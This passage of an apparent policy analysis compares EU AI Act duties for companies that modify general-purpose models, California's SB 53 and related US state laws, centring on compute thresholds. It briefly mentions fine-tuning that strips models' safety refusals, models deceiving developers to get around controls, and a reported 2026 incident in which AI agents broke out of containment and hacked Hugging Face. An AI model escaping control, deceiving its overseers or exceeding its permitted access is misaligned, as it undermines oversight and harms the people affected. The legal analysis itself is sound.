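A modifier that crosses the threshold has to do only part of the work required of the original provider. Following Recital 109, the Commission limits the technical documentation to information about the modification, and the copyright policy and training summary to the data used for it. If the pharmacy's fine-tuner became a provider, it would describe its own dataset and training method, and could leave documenting the 15 trillion original tokens to the first developer. A modifier based outside the EU would also need to appoint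 a representative there, unless its model qualified for the open-source exemption.

A modifier has heavier duties if the original model has systemic risk. The Commission then presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, so the modifier must notify the Commission and comply with Article 55. The guidelines set out reduced Article 53 duties for modifiers but no reduced Article 55 duties. Reducing the Article 55 duties would be difficult, because a company can document its own changes separately but can only test the model as a whole.

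### Many small modifications

Suppose four companies modify a model in turn, each using 20% of the original compute. Together they have added 80%, but none has exceeded the one-third threshold. The Commission doesn't explain whether to add these amounts together. It also doesn't make clear whether "the original model" means the first developer's version or the version each company received. If it means the version each company received, the threshold rises with every modification. The same doubt arises when one company makes several modifications over a year, although the case for adding them up is stronger there.

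The draft guidelines addressed one version of this problem. According to Hacker and Holweg, the draft would also have made a modifier a provider if its compute, added to that of the original model, first took the total past 10^25 FLOP. They approved because this would have stopped companies from avoiding the systemic-risk duties by splitting a model's development among themselves. The section on modifiers in the final guidelines doesn't include this condition.

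Because of this omission, a model can reach the size at which the Act presumes systemic risk without any company clearly owing the duties that follow. Suppose a model was trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the systemic-risk threshold, and a modifier adds 2 × 10^24. The Commission's counting rules include the compute behind reused weights in the new model's total, so the modified model, at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the threshold. But the modifier used less than a third of the original compute, so the indicator suggests that it is not a provider. The Commission could still designate the model, but it would first have to learn that the model existed.

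### Cheap changes with large effects

The main criticism of the rule is that compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's behaviour. Hacker and Holweg point to "emergent misalignment", in which a small amount of fine-tuning makes a model behave badly in ways nobody intended. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) gives a medical example in which fine-tuning reduced how often a model recommended urgent care from 29.0% to 10.8%. A drop like that could be dangerous in the pharmacy's chatbot, and an estimate of training compute would not detect it.

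Because the one-third figure is only an indicator, the Commission could in principle treat a dangerous modification as significant even if it used little compute. Its texts are inconsistent on this. The guidelines expressly allow exceptions above and below the threshold that defines a general-purpose model, but they contain no such statement about modifiers. In its published answers, the Commission writes that modifiers become providers "specifically" when they exceed one third. A company that relied on that answer would have a reasonable complaint if the Commission later pursued it over a modification that used 0.1% of the original model's training compute.

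Modified models may also escape regulation altogether, as Sun and colleagues point out, citing Holtman and Chin (2025). Suppose a company fine-tunes an open-weight model until it no longer refuses dangerous requests, then uploads the result. The original developer has documented and assessed only its own version. The company that modified the model used too little compute to count as a provider under the indicator. If it uploads only the weights, without an interface, the rules for AI systems probably don't apply to it either.

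This criticism is much stronger for systemic-risk models than for ordinary ones. If the pharmacy's fine-tuner became the provider of an ordinary model, it would have to document its training data and respect copyright, but Articles 53 and 54 would not require it to check whether the chatbot recommends safe doses. Lowering the threshold for ordinary models would therefore produce more documents and perhaps little extra safety. With a systemic-risk model, no one has to evaluate the modified version that people use unless the modifier counts as its provider.

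The Act's failure to define "AI model" also makes it unclear what a company must change to count as having modified one. In practice, the one-third rule leaves system prompts outside the model because writing a prompt uses no training compute. Sun and colleagues' definition also excludes them. But without a definition in the Act, someone can still argue that a prompt that transforms a model's behaviour has modified the model.

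### Testing behaviour instead of counting compute

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose measuring what changed. They would score the original and modified models in four broad areas, such as quantitative and logical reasoning, and add up the absolute differences:

d = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + |a₃ − b₃| + |a₄ − b₄|

Here the a's are the original model's scores and the b's are the modified model's. Suppose the original scores are 5, 4, 6 and 3. One company's modification raises the first score to 6, a distance of 1, and another company's then raises the second score from 4 to 6, a distance of 2. The distance from the original to the final model is 3, the sum of the two steps. The straight-line distance would be √5, or about 2.2, which understates the accumulated change. The steps add up this way as long as later modifications don't reverse earlier ones, which offers a way to handle many small changes.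 The one-third rule has no way to do this.

Their other measure compares the two models' answers to individual questions. It takes the rate at which the models agree and adjusts for the agreement that two unrelated models of the same accuracy would show:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models agree 80% of the time and would agree 60% of the time by chance, κ is 0.2 / 0.4, or 0.5. A value of 1 means they always give the same answer with complete confidence. κ can detect narrower changes, but it depends heavily on which questions the tester chooses. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the broad scores, on the grounds that the law defines these models by their wide range of abilities.

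As it stands, the measure that Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer could miss the sort of modification that most worries critics of the one-third rule. A model that has lost its tendency to refuse dangerous requests may reason as well as before, so its scores would barely change. The researchers recognise that a model's "propensities", and therefore its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding propensities to the profile but leave the details to future work.

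They also set no threshold, which they consider a policy decision, and they admit that testing every modification would be moderately burdensome. They suggest studying the most common methods of modification to find predictors that take less work to measure. For instance, researchers could store a model's weights at progressively lower numerical precision, measure how much its scores change each time, and use the results to set a limit on precision. Compute might be a good predictor for some methods, but it is unlikely to be one for all of them, since removing an ability from a model is much easier than adding one.

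Hacker and Holweg keep the one-third figure but add "consequence scanning", a structured assessment of what could go wrong because of the modification. Exceeding the compute threshold would normally make a company a provider, and so would a scan that revealed a major new risk. They regard the following changes as usually insubstantial:

- connecting a retrieval database;
- writing a system prompt, or building a custom chatbot from prompts and documents;
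- brief fine-tuning on harmless data.

They regard these as usually substantial:

- fine-tuning that shifts the model to a new field or uses a very large dataset;
- reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, which rewards the model for answers that people or another model prefer;
- altering the weights to remove safeguards.

They put distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, in a separate category and would generally treat the result as a new model.

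Applied to four changes, the three tests give different answers about whether the company responsible becomes a provider:

| Change | One-third rule | Pacchiardi and colleagues' broad scores | Hacker and Holweg |
|---|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | No | No | Only if it creates a major risk |
| Brief fine-tuning on pharmacists' answers | No | Only if broad abilities change enough | Only if it creates a major risk |
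| Brief fine-tuning that removes refusals | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Further training with half the original compute | Yes | Only if broad abilities change enough | Yes, barring extensive evidence to the contrary |

Of the three tests, only Hacker and Holweg's reliably catches the removal of safeguards, but it is also the least predictable. A company must judge how serious a risk is to find out whether it has a legal duty to assess risks, and companies that would rather not know are the most likely to misjudge it. The test also blurs the boundary between models and systems. Someone who writes a system prompt ordering a chatbot to produce hate speech could become a *model* provider, although the model is unchanged. Hacker and Holweg are more restrained about retrieval, where they would reserve model-provider status for potential catastrophes, such as those involving nuclear or biological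 material. If an industrial chatbot gives dangerous advice because someone loaded outdated maintenance manuals, they would leave the matter to liability law and the rules on high-risk systems.

The choice of test could also matter outside the AI Act. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by December 2026, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can be liable as a manufacturer for injuries. Hacker and Holweg argue that a company that becomes a new provider under the AI Act should automatically count as a new manufacturer under the directive. The Commission's guidelines expressly do not apply to liability law, so a fine-tuner that stays far below the one-third threshold could still have to compensate a customer who took the wrong dose.

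### Enforcement since August 2026

The rules on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55. The Office has also opened a reporting channel for companies that build on other companies' models. This could help it discover modifications that nobody has notified it about.

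*EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, October 2026) describes draft procedural rules under which any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period for imposing fines, up to a maximum of ten years. A modifier that misjudges its status could therefore be fined many years later.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) do not bind companies, and the Court of Justice could replace their one-third rule with a different reading of Recital 97. The Commission has promised to revise the guidelines when experience or technology requires it, but in May 2026 its guidelines page still listed only the July 2025 text.

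## California's SB 53: duties on companies that train frontier models

SB 53 applies to companies that train very large models, so some of its duties begin before a company has released anything. A company that modifies someone else's model falls under the law only if the modification counts as training a model of that size, and the statute is unclear about when it does.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, with some provisions starting later, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026).

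### From foundation model to large frontier developer

SB 53's definitions are in Section 22757.11 of California's Business and Professions Code, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces. They start with "artificial intelligence model", which California defines in words the AI Act uses for an AI system, and each later definition narrows the one before.

A *foundation model* is an AI model that is trained on broad data, designed for "generality of output", and adaptable to many distinct tasks. A model built only to predict protein shapes would not qualify, however much compute its developer used.

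A *frontier model* is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The 8-billion-parameter model behind the pharmacy's chatbot took 7.2 × 10^23 operations to train, less than a hundredth of that.

A *frontier developer* is a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. Because intended compute counts, a company planning a large enough run becomes a frontier developer the day the run starts, perhaps months before the model is finished. The definition doesn't require the company to sell anything or to be based in California.

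A frontier developer counts as a *large frontier developer* if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it. The revenue doesn't have to come from AI, so a small laboratory owned by a large retailer could qualify. An independent laboratory that had raised billions from investors but sold almost nothing would not qualify.

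A company that is a frontier developer because of one model can have few duties for its others. Suppose the developer of the model in the pharmacy's chatbot has also trained a much bigger one that qualifies as a frontier model. The developer's published framework and model reports must cover the bigger model, but they don't have to cover the chatbot's model because it isn't a frontier model.

### Duties on the company, the model and the event

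The duties in AGORA's copy of the enacted text fall into three groups:

| What the duty concerns | Duty | Which frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | Large only |
| The company | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | All |
| The company | Make no such statement about following its own framework | Large only |
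| The model | Publish basic facts about a new or substantially modified model on release | All |
| The model | Add summaries of its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators | Large only |
| The event | Report critical safety incidents to the state | All |

Most of SB 53's requirements apply only to companies above both the compute and revenue thresholds (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the capabilities it treats as dangerous, its safeguards, its protection of unreleased weights against theft, and the risks of using its models internally. The company decides what the framework says on each subject, including which capabilities are dangerous and what to do about them, but it must then do what it wrote. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.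 The ban on misleading statements exempts statements that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances.

The model report is due when a company "deploys" a model, which means making it available to others to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. This includes offering the weights for download, but not giving the model to an outside laboratory mainly for testing. A smaller frontier developer's report need only give the company's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions. Companies may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from these documents if they explain the redactions.

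Developers usually have 15 days to report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, which also accepts reports from the public. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the civil penalties, which depend on the severity of the violation and do not apply to smaller developers. The law's whistleblower rules apply to frontier developers of any size. An employee who manages the risk of critical incidents can sue a developer that retaliates against them for a protected disclosure, and a court may award legal fees. These rules also cover more models than the rest of the law, because they define catastrophic risk in terms of *foundation* models rather than frontier models. They therefore protect such an employee who reports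 a grave danger from a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

### The definition that connects the duties

All three groups depend on the term "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's creation, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

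- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human supervision;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The statute requires both the scale of harm and one of these kinds of behaviour, although the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists them as alternatives. If the pharmacy's chatbot ran on a frontier model and its bad advice killed 60 customers over a year, that would not be a catastrophe under SB 53, because the deaths would not come from a single incident and wrong advice about doses is not on the list. The definition also excludes risks from information publicly available elsewhere, lawful federal activity, and other software where the model did not materially contribute to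 the harm.

This definition of catastrophic risk determines what a large developer's framework has to manage and which assessments its model reports have to summarise. Only two of the four kinds of critical safety incident depend on it. One is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and the other is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases such a risk. The deception need not have hurt anyone, but it must have happened outside a test designed to provoke it. The remaining two are loss of control over a model, and unauthorised access to, alteration of or theft of its weights. Both require a death or bodily injury, though one injured person is enough.

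### Two readings of a modification

The 10^26 threshold applies to the combined compute of the first training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If one company trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and later spends another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, and the result is a frontier model.

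The outcome is much less clear when different companies carry out the two stages. *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, 2025) uses the example of Airbnb, which relies heavily on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Suppose Alibaba trained a Qwen model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and Airbnb fine-tuned it for customer service with a tiny fraction of that.

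On a cumulative reading, the compute used to train the old model counts toward the new one. The new model is then a frontier model trained by Airbnb, and Airbnb's revenue makes it a large frontier developer. Airbnb would therefore have to publish a framework covering nuclear weapons and rogue AI because it had adjusted a customer-service bot. On an own-compute reading, Airbnb is not a frontier developer, because it did not itself use more than 10^26 operations.

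The readings differ on two of these four cases:

| Case | Cumulative reading | Own-compute reading |
|---|---|---|
| A company trains a model with 7 × 10^25, then adds 4 × 10^25 | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| Airbnb briefly fine-tunes a 2 × 10^26 model | Airbnb is a frontier developer | Airbnb is not |
| One company uses 9 × 10^25 and another adds 2 × 10^25 | The second is a frontier developer | Neither is |
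| A company adds 1.5 × 10^26 to someone else's model | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |

Curl thinks the statute seems to require the cumulative count, but the phrase he quotes from it, "pre-training, fine-tuning", is not in the enacted definition. The better argument for his view is that the enacted text counts "the original training run" without specifying who carried it out. The statute defines a frontier developer as someone who has used enough compute to meet that same specification, so compute from the original run might also count towards the total of whoever later modifies the model.

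The own-compute reading seems stronger. The definition of a frontier developer refers to compute that "the person has used, or intends to use", and it would be odd to say that Airbnb used operations that Alibaba performed before Airbnb downloaded anything. "The developer" who modifies a preceding model also most naturally means the company that made that model. The legislature's findings also support this reading, since lawmakers wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier and expected that those companies' models might need "additional legislation" later. However, the act requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, and no available court ruling settles the point.

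Airbnb would have a second defence if its fine-tuning turned Qwen into a model that only handles bookings and refunds. The company could argue that the result is not a foundation model, because it had not designed it for generality of output.

Each reading has a practical drawback. Counting cumulative compute requires information that the modifier often lacks. Alibaba, for example, has not disclosed how much compute it used to train Qwen. The statute has no fallback figure like the European Commission's for when the original compute is unknown. Counting only the modifier's own compute would let application companies such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, or Harvey, which serves law firms, offer fine-tuned models near the frontier with little oversight. Curl suggests counting cumulative compute but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business, so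 that the law would cover Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb.

Distillation, in which a small "student" model is trained to imitate a larger "teacher", raises another difficulty. The student is a separate model, not a modified version of the teacher, so the teacher's compute probably doesn't count towards the student's total. Curl worries that a company could train a large teacher and release only the student to escape the law. The company would still be a frontier developer because it had trained the teacher, so it would have to report incidents involving the teacher and, if it were large, have a framework. But it could release the student without a model report.

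It is unclear whether SB 53 covers companies that modify frontier models, but mostly for companies that have never trained one themselves. A frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a substantially modified version of "an existing frontier model", and the text does not require that model to be its own. Google, which trains frontier models, would therefore apparently have to publish a report if it released a substantially modified version of another company's model, whether or not modifying a model is enough to make a company a frontier developer.

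### The developer decides what is substantial

SB 53 does not define "substantially modified", but it requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. One company could use a compute figure like the Commission's one third, and another could retest the model after every update and publish a report when its scores on dangerous tasks rise. The second method would catch a short training run that removed a model's refusals, which the Commission's compute figure misses.

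A large developer could set a very high threshold for treating a model as substantially modified, which is a weakness of the law. The Attorney General can penalise the developer for breaking its own rule, but the statute sets no minimum standard for that rule. Smaller frontier developers must also publish reports on substantially modified models, but because they don't need a framework, they don't have to state how they identify such models.

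### SB 1047 and the modifications of strangers

California's legislature had already passed a more precise rule for companies that modify models. Under SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, a company that fine-tuned a covered model would have been responsible for the result as a developer if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Airbnb's customer-service bot would have fallen far below the computing threshold. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second, would have to run continuously for about 35 days to reach it.

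For a model trained with 10^26 operations, SB 1047's fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 would have been almost the same as the Commission's one third. The gap widens for larger models. If the original model took 10^27 operations, a developer modifying it would cross the Commission's threshold at about 3.3 × 10^26, while SB 1047's would have stayed the same. A fixed threshold is easier to apply because the developer only needs to know its own compute and costs.

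SB 1047 was also much stricter than SB 53. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it would have required safety protocols before training began, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely, with penalties of up to 10% of the cost of compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. Lawfare reports that Newsom objected to it as a blanket restriction on all applications of frontier AI. SB 53, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described as "much narrower", dropped the stricter duties and the separate threshold for fine-tuning.

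One of the main complaints about SB 1047 was that it might hold developers responsible for what other people did to their models. The complaint had a basis in the bill, which counted a copy fine-tuned below its compute threshold as a "derivative" of the original. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor the derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That duty would have been demanding for a company that releases its weights, because people it doesn't know could modify the model.

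The same complaint mostly fails against SB 53 as enacted. The frontier developer that deploys a new version of a model must publish the report on it, so the company that released the original weights has no such duty when a stranger uploads an altered copy. The law also creates no penalty for the harm that the copy causes.

Two weaker versions of the complaint still hold. First, deploying a model includes making it available for modification, so a large developer that releases open weights has to consider in its framework the foreseeable risk that people will remove the safeguards. Second, every frontier developer must report incidents involving "its frontier models", with no guidance on whether a copy altered by someone else still counts as one. If the licence forbids removing safeguards and someone does so, a resulting injury might qualify as harm from an "unauthorized" modification of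 the weights. The original developer would then have to report the incident, but only after discovering it.

### The law in its first year

In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a contained environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state decided the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The decision fits the law's text. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a catastrophic risk requires mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. A developer need not report a break-in below those levels unless the model also deceived the developer in a way that raised catastrophic risk. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, considers Newsom's choice of the narrower law a mistake.

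Newsom has since moved towards stricter rules. In September 2026 he issued an executive order asking state agencies for recommendations, which his office published in November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes mandatory independent testing throughout training and deployment, wider incident reporting, and powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. The state, rather than each company, would set baseline standards.

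That last proposal would change what SB 53's central duty requires, because a company could no longer comply by keeping promises it chose itself. The announcement also refers to standards for "all AI companies", which could extend the law well beyond frontier developers. These are recommendations, and the legislature would have to act on them. California bills usually take effect the following January (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*), and a bill that takes effect sooner needs a two-thirds vote or some other special route.

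Federal law could displace SB 53 before then, because the act yields wherever federal law preempts (overrides) it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the federal government has actively opposed state rules on frontier AI, and Moses adds that a Justice Department task force is targeting state laws, including California's. A House draft from a Republican and a Democrat would impose a three-year ban on state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The ban would cover laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A Senate draft would also override state AI laws while letting the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

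California's decision to regulate companies because they train models is a disadvantage under the wording of the House draft, since such a law clearly targets development. A state rule on how employers use hiring software would have a better chance of surviving. SB 53 does let developers meet its incident-reporting rules by following a federal standard instead, if the Office of Emergency Services designates one that is at least as strict.

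New York has adopted much of California's design. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally applied to developers that spent at least $100 million on compute, expressly covered distilled models, and prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments in March 2026 replaced the spending floor and the language on distillation with California's definitions, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). The uncertainty about Airbnb therefore applies in New York too. New York is stricter on incident reporting, with a 72-hour deadline, and on fines, which reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Large frontier developers must register with the state by 1 January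 2027, when the act takes effect, and the Attorney General has set up a unit to enforce it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has enacted a similar law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with California's and New York's as laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### The yearly review of who is covered

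SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department can only recommend changes. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that earlier drafts of the bill would have let the Attorney General rewrite the definitions by regulation, but the final version leaves that to the legislature. The EU is more flexible here because the Commission can amend the AI Act's compute threshold without a new statute.

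A year after SB 53 passed, which companies it should cover is still an open choice, according to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice (Ziosi et al., 2026). Under the statute, the department must consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, and consult companies, academics and the open-source community. It should prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a company know before training whether the law will cover it.

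The last three criteria favour the own-compute reading. Airbnb knows how much compute it used for fine-tuning and can show its records to an inspector. Under the cumulative reading, neither Airbnb nor California could be sure whether the law covered Airbnb without figures that Alibaba does not disclose. A fixed fine-tuning threshold like SB 1047's would also do well on these criteria, and it would cover companies that spend heavily on modifying models.

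Outsiders can only partly verify even the basic threshold, because developers of closed models often don't publish the figures needed to estimate training compute. Revenue is easier to check when a company is publicly traded and publishes audited accounts. It is harder to check for a private laboratory with a complicated ownership structure, because its affiliates' revenue counts too.

The criteria can also conflict with the review's purpose of keeping the definitions aimed at the actual frontier. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to commission a definition based on dangerous capabilities. Such a definition might identify risky models more accurately, but a company could not know whether it covered a model until at least some of the training was done. The department also has no mandate to review the phrase "substantially modified", so each large developer will continue to define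 it for itself.

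## Compute thresholds and the proposal to regulate companies by spending

A company comes under SB 53 by training a large enough model. In July 2025, shortly before California enacted the law, Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed regulating every company that spends more than $1 billion a year on frontier AI research, regardless of the size of any model it trains.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. American regulators approve drugs product by product, which works because a drug takes years to develop and rarely becomes riskier after it ships. A financial product can suddenly become dangerous if something else in the bank fails, so many financial rules apply to the bank as a whole. Similarly, an AI developer might use a badly behaved model to train its successors or to monitor the company's security, which would spread the fault.

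### The argument against model-based triggers

They first criticize thresholds based on training compute. The 10^26 threshold in SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, was a rough guess at where the generation of models after GPT-4 would fall. No research had found that models become dangerous at that size. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, which owed its gains largely to reinforcement learning and to "thinking" for longer before it answered. Thinking for longer uses inference compute, the computation a model performs while responding to a user, which a training threshold doesn't count. OpenAI also released o1-mini, which outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding but was almost certainly below 10^26.

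Even training compute is hard to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include the computation used to generate synthetic training data, or to test a technique that failed to improve the model. If a model keeps learning after release, all the computation used to run it might count as training. They also imagine that a covered model discovers a more efficient architecture, which the developer then uses to train a powerful successor below the threshold.

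Lawmakers can decide what compute counts towards a threshold, but they may decide differently. For example, the European Commission counts the compute used to generate some synthetic data when deciding whether a model poses systemic risk, whereas SB 53's definition mentions only the original training run and later modifications. The same model could therefore have different compute totals under the two laws.

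A second difficulty is deciding when a model is new. Developers fine-tune old models, combine them and connect them to other software, and a report after every small adjustment would be pointless. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have a covered company report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in its models. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to make its systems much more capable or dangerous, whether or not anyone called the result a new model. The company would not have to decide which models are new, but it would still have to judge which gains are "substantial", which is at least closer to what a regulator wants to know.

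Some risks do not come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a training method and use it to build a powerful model of its own, or an employee might sabotage a developer's safety systems. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to address the theft of unreleased weights, but that requirement does not cover training methods. Models can also be more dangerous in combination. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer has a highly capable autonomous agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a much weaker model that has it. Tests of either model alone could miss what the two could do together.

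### The sample trigger and the hybrid

Under the sample wording, a "covered frontier developer" is a person or company that spent more than $1 billion on covered research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Covered research means developing or training advanced models on extensive, diverse data. The research must have the express or foreseeable aim of producing a model that can do a wide range of tasks, with reasoning or adaptability at least comparable to a typical person's. A bank that spent $2 billion on software to detect fraud would not qualify. Applying this definition therefore still requires deciding what kind of model a company is trying to build, but it doesn't require deciding where one model ends and the next begins.

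Ball and Ramakrishnan present the $1 billion trigger as an illustration and suggest that lawmakers could count only spending on compute. Ball has since worked in the White House's science office and, as Ziosi and colleagues note, moved to OpenAI, which the trigger would almost certainly cover.

In Ball and Ramakrishnan's hybrid, training one large model brings the whole company, including its smaller models, under the law. As an alternative to the 10^26 threshold, they suggest at least $100 million spent on training compute. They consider the hybrid a sensible intermediate step, although it keeps some of the weaknesses of a model-based trigger. SB 53 resembles it, but most of the statute's duties are tied to frontier models, which matters a great deal if a company's best new models are too small to qualify.

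### Frontier models below the threshold

In October 2025, Orrick warned in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that more models could cross the threshold as computing improved and investment continued, bringing more developers under the law. The threshold may also miss some frontier models. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's internal measurements in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

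The figure roughly matches what SB 53 counts because it includes training after the initial run, as backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform*. Vladimir Nesov commented there that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models to have used more. The disclosure therefore doesn't show that Anthropic is outside SB 53.

Suppose a company with more than $500 million in revenue trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations in 2025. In 2026 it releases a better one that took 8 × 10^25. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who "has trained" a frontier model, with no expiry date, so the company keeps its status. Its duties for the new model are another matter:

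- **Framework.** The company must still have one, but it can leave out the new model. If the company has deleted the old model, the framework may have almost nothing to manage.
- **Model report.** The company owes none for the new model.
- **Incident reports.** If the new model escapes the company's control and someone is injured, the company probably has no duty to tell the state.
- **Whistleblowers.** Protection continues, because these provisions refer to the wider category of foundation models.

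A rival that had never trained a model with more than 8 × 10^25 operations would not be a frontier developer under SB 53, even if its model were the best in the world, because the threshold is 10^26. SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally, but that helps with ambiguous phrases, and the numerical threshold is not ambiguous.

SB 53 counts the compute used to improve a model as well as the compute used to train it, so it can cover one model and exempt a more capable one. Suppose a developer trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and then improves it three times, using 1.5 × 10^25 each time. The third improved version has a total of 1.15 × 10^26, which is above the 10^26 threshold, so it is a frontier model. A new model trained from scratch with 9 × 10^25 would fall below the threshold, even if it were much more capable.

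California could close part of the gap without changing the compute threshold by extending a large frontier developer's duties to all its foundation models, which would fully implement the hybrid approach. Covering a rival that had never crossed the threshold would require a lower threshold or a different trigger. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. The disclosure supports that request, but a lower threshold would also give Anthropic more duties, so self-interest is not an obvious reason to doubt the figures.

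The California Department of Technology said on its *transparency in frontier ai act* page that it would review only comments received before 1 June 2026, six months before Kaplan wrote. But the statute requires the department to assess "recent evidence and developments" in its yearly recommendations, and it would be strange to leave Kaplan's work out.

### How long the EU's lower line will last

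The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is low enough to cover a model trained with 8 × 10^25. The AI Act presumes that such a model poses systemic risk, so its provider must evaluate it. But Anthropic also disclosed, without giving exact figures, that in many cases its models used considerably less than 10^26 operations, and some could be close to the EU's threshold or below it.

The EU's tenfold margin is temporary if training methods keep improving. If better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of three each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need only 10^25 in about 2.1 years (ln 10 / ln 3). With a factor of two, it would take about 3.3 years.

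The Commission can respond by lowering the threshold or by designating individual models below it, which should work reasonably well for a famous company's flagship model.

### The case for keeping compute

Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves write that nobody has yet devised a better model-based proxy for dangerous capabilities. A developer can also estimate compute before training, but nobody can predict as confidently whether the finished model could help someone make a pathogen.

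A high threshold also spares small companies. At an assumed price of $2 per hour for a chip that performs 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40% of its capacity, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million. On the same assumptions, a run at 10^25 costs about $14 million, which many more companies can afford. If California lowered the threshold that far, small firms would depend mainly on the revenue condition for protection. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53's combination of compute and revenue for its clear, limited scope, though it argues that the definition of a frontier model could be better.

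Kaplan's evidence counts against measuring compute *per training run*, but not against measuring compute in general. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 operations, even without limiting the speed of its research. But he calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

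Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this relationship, in which progress in software is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

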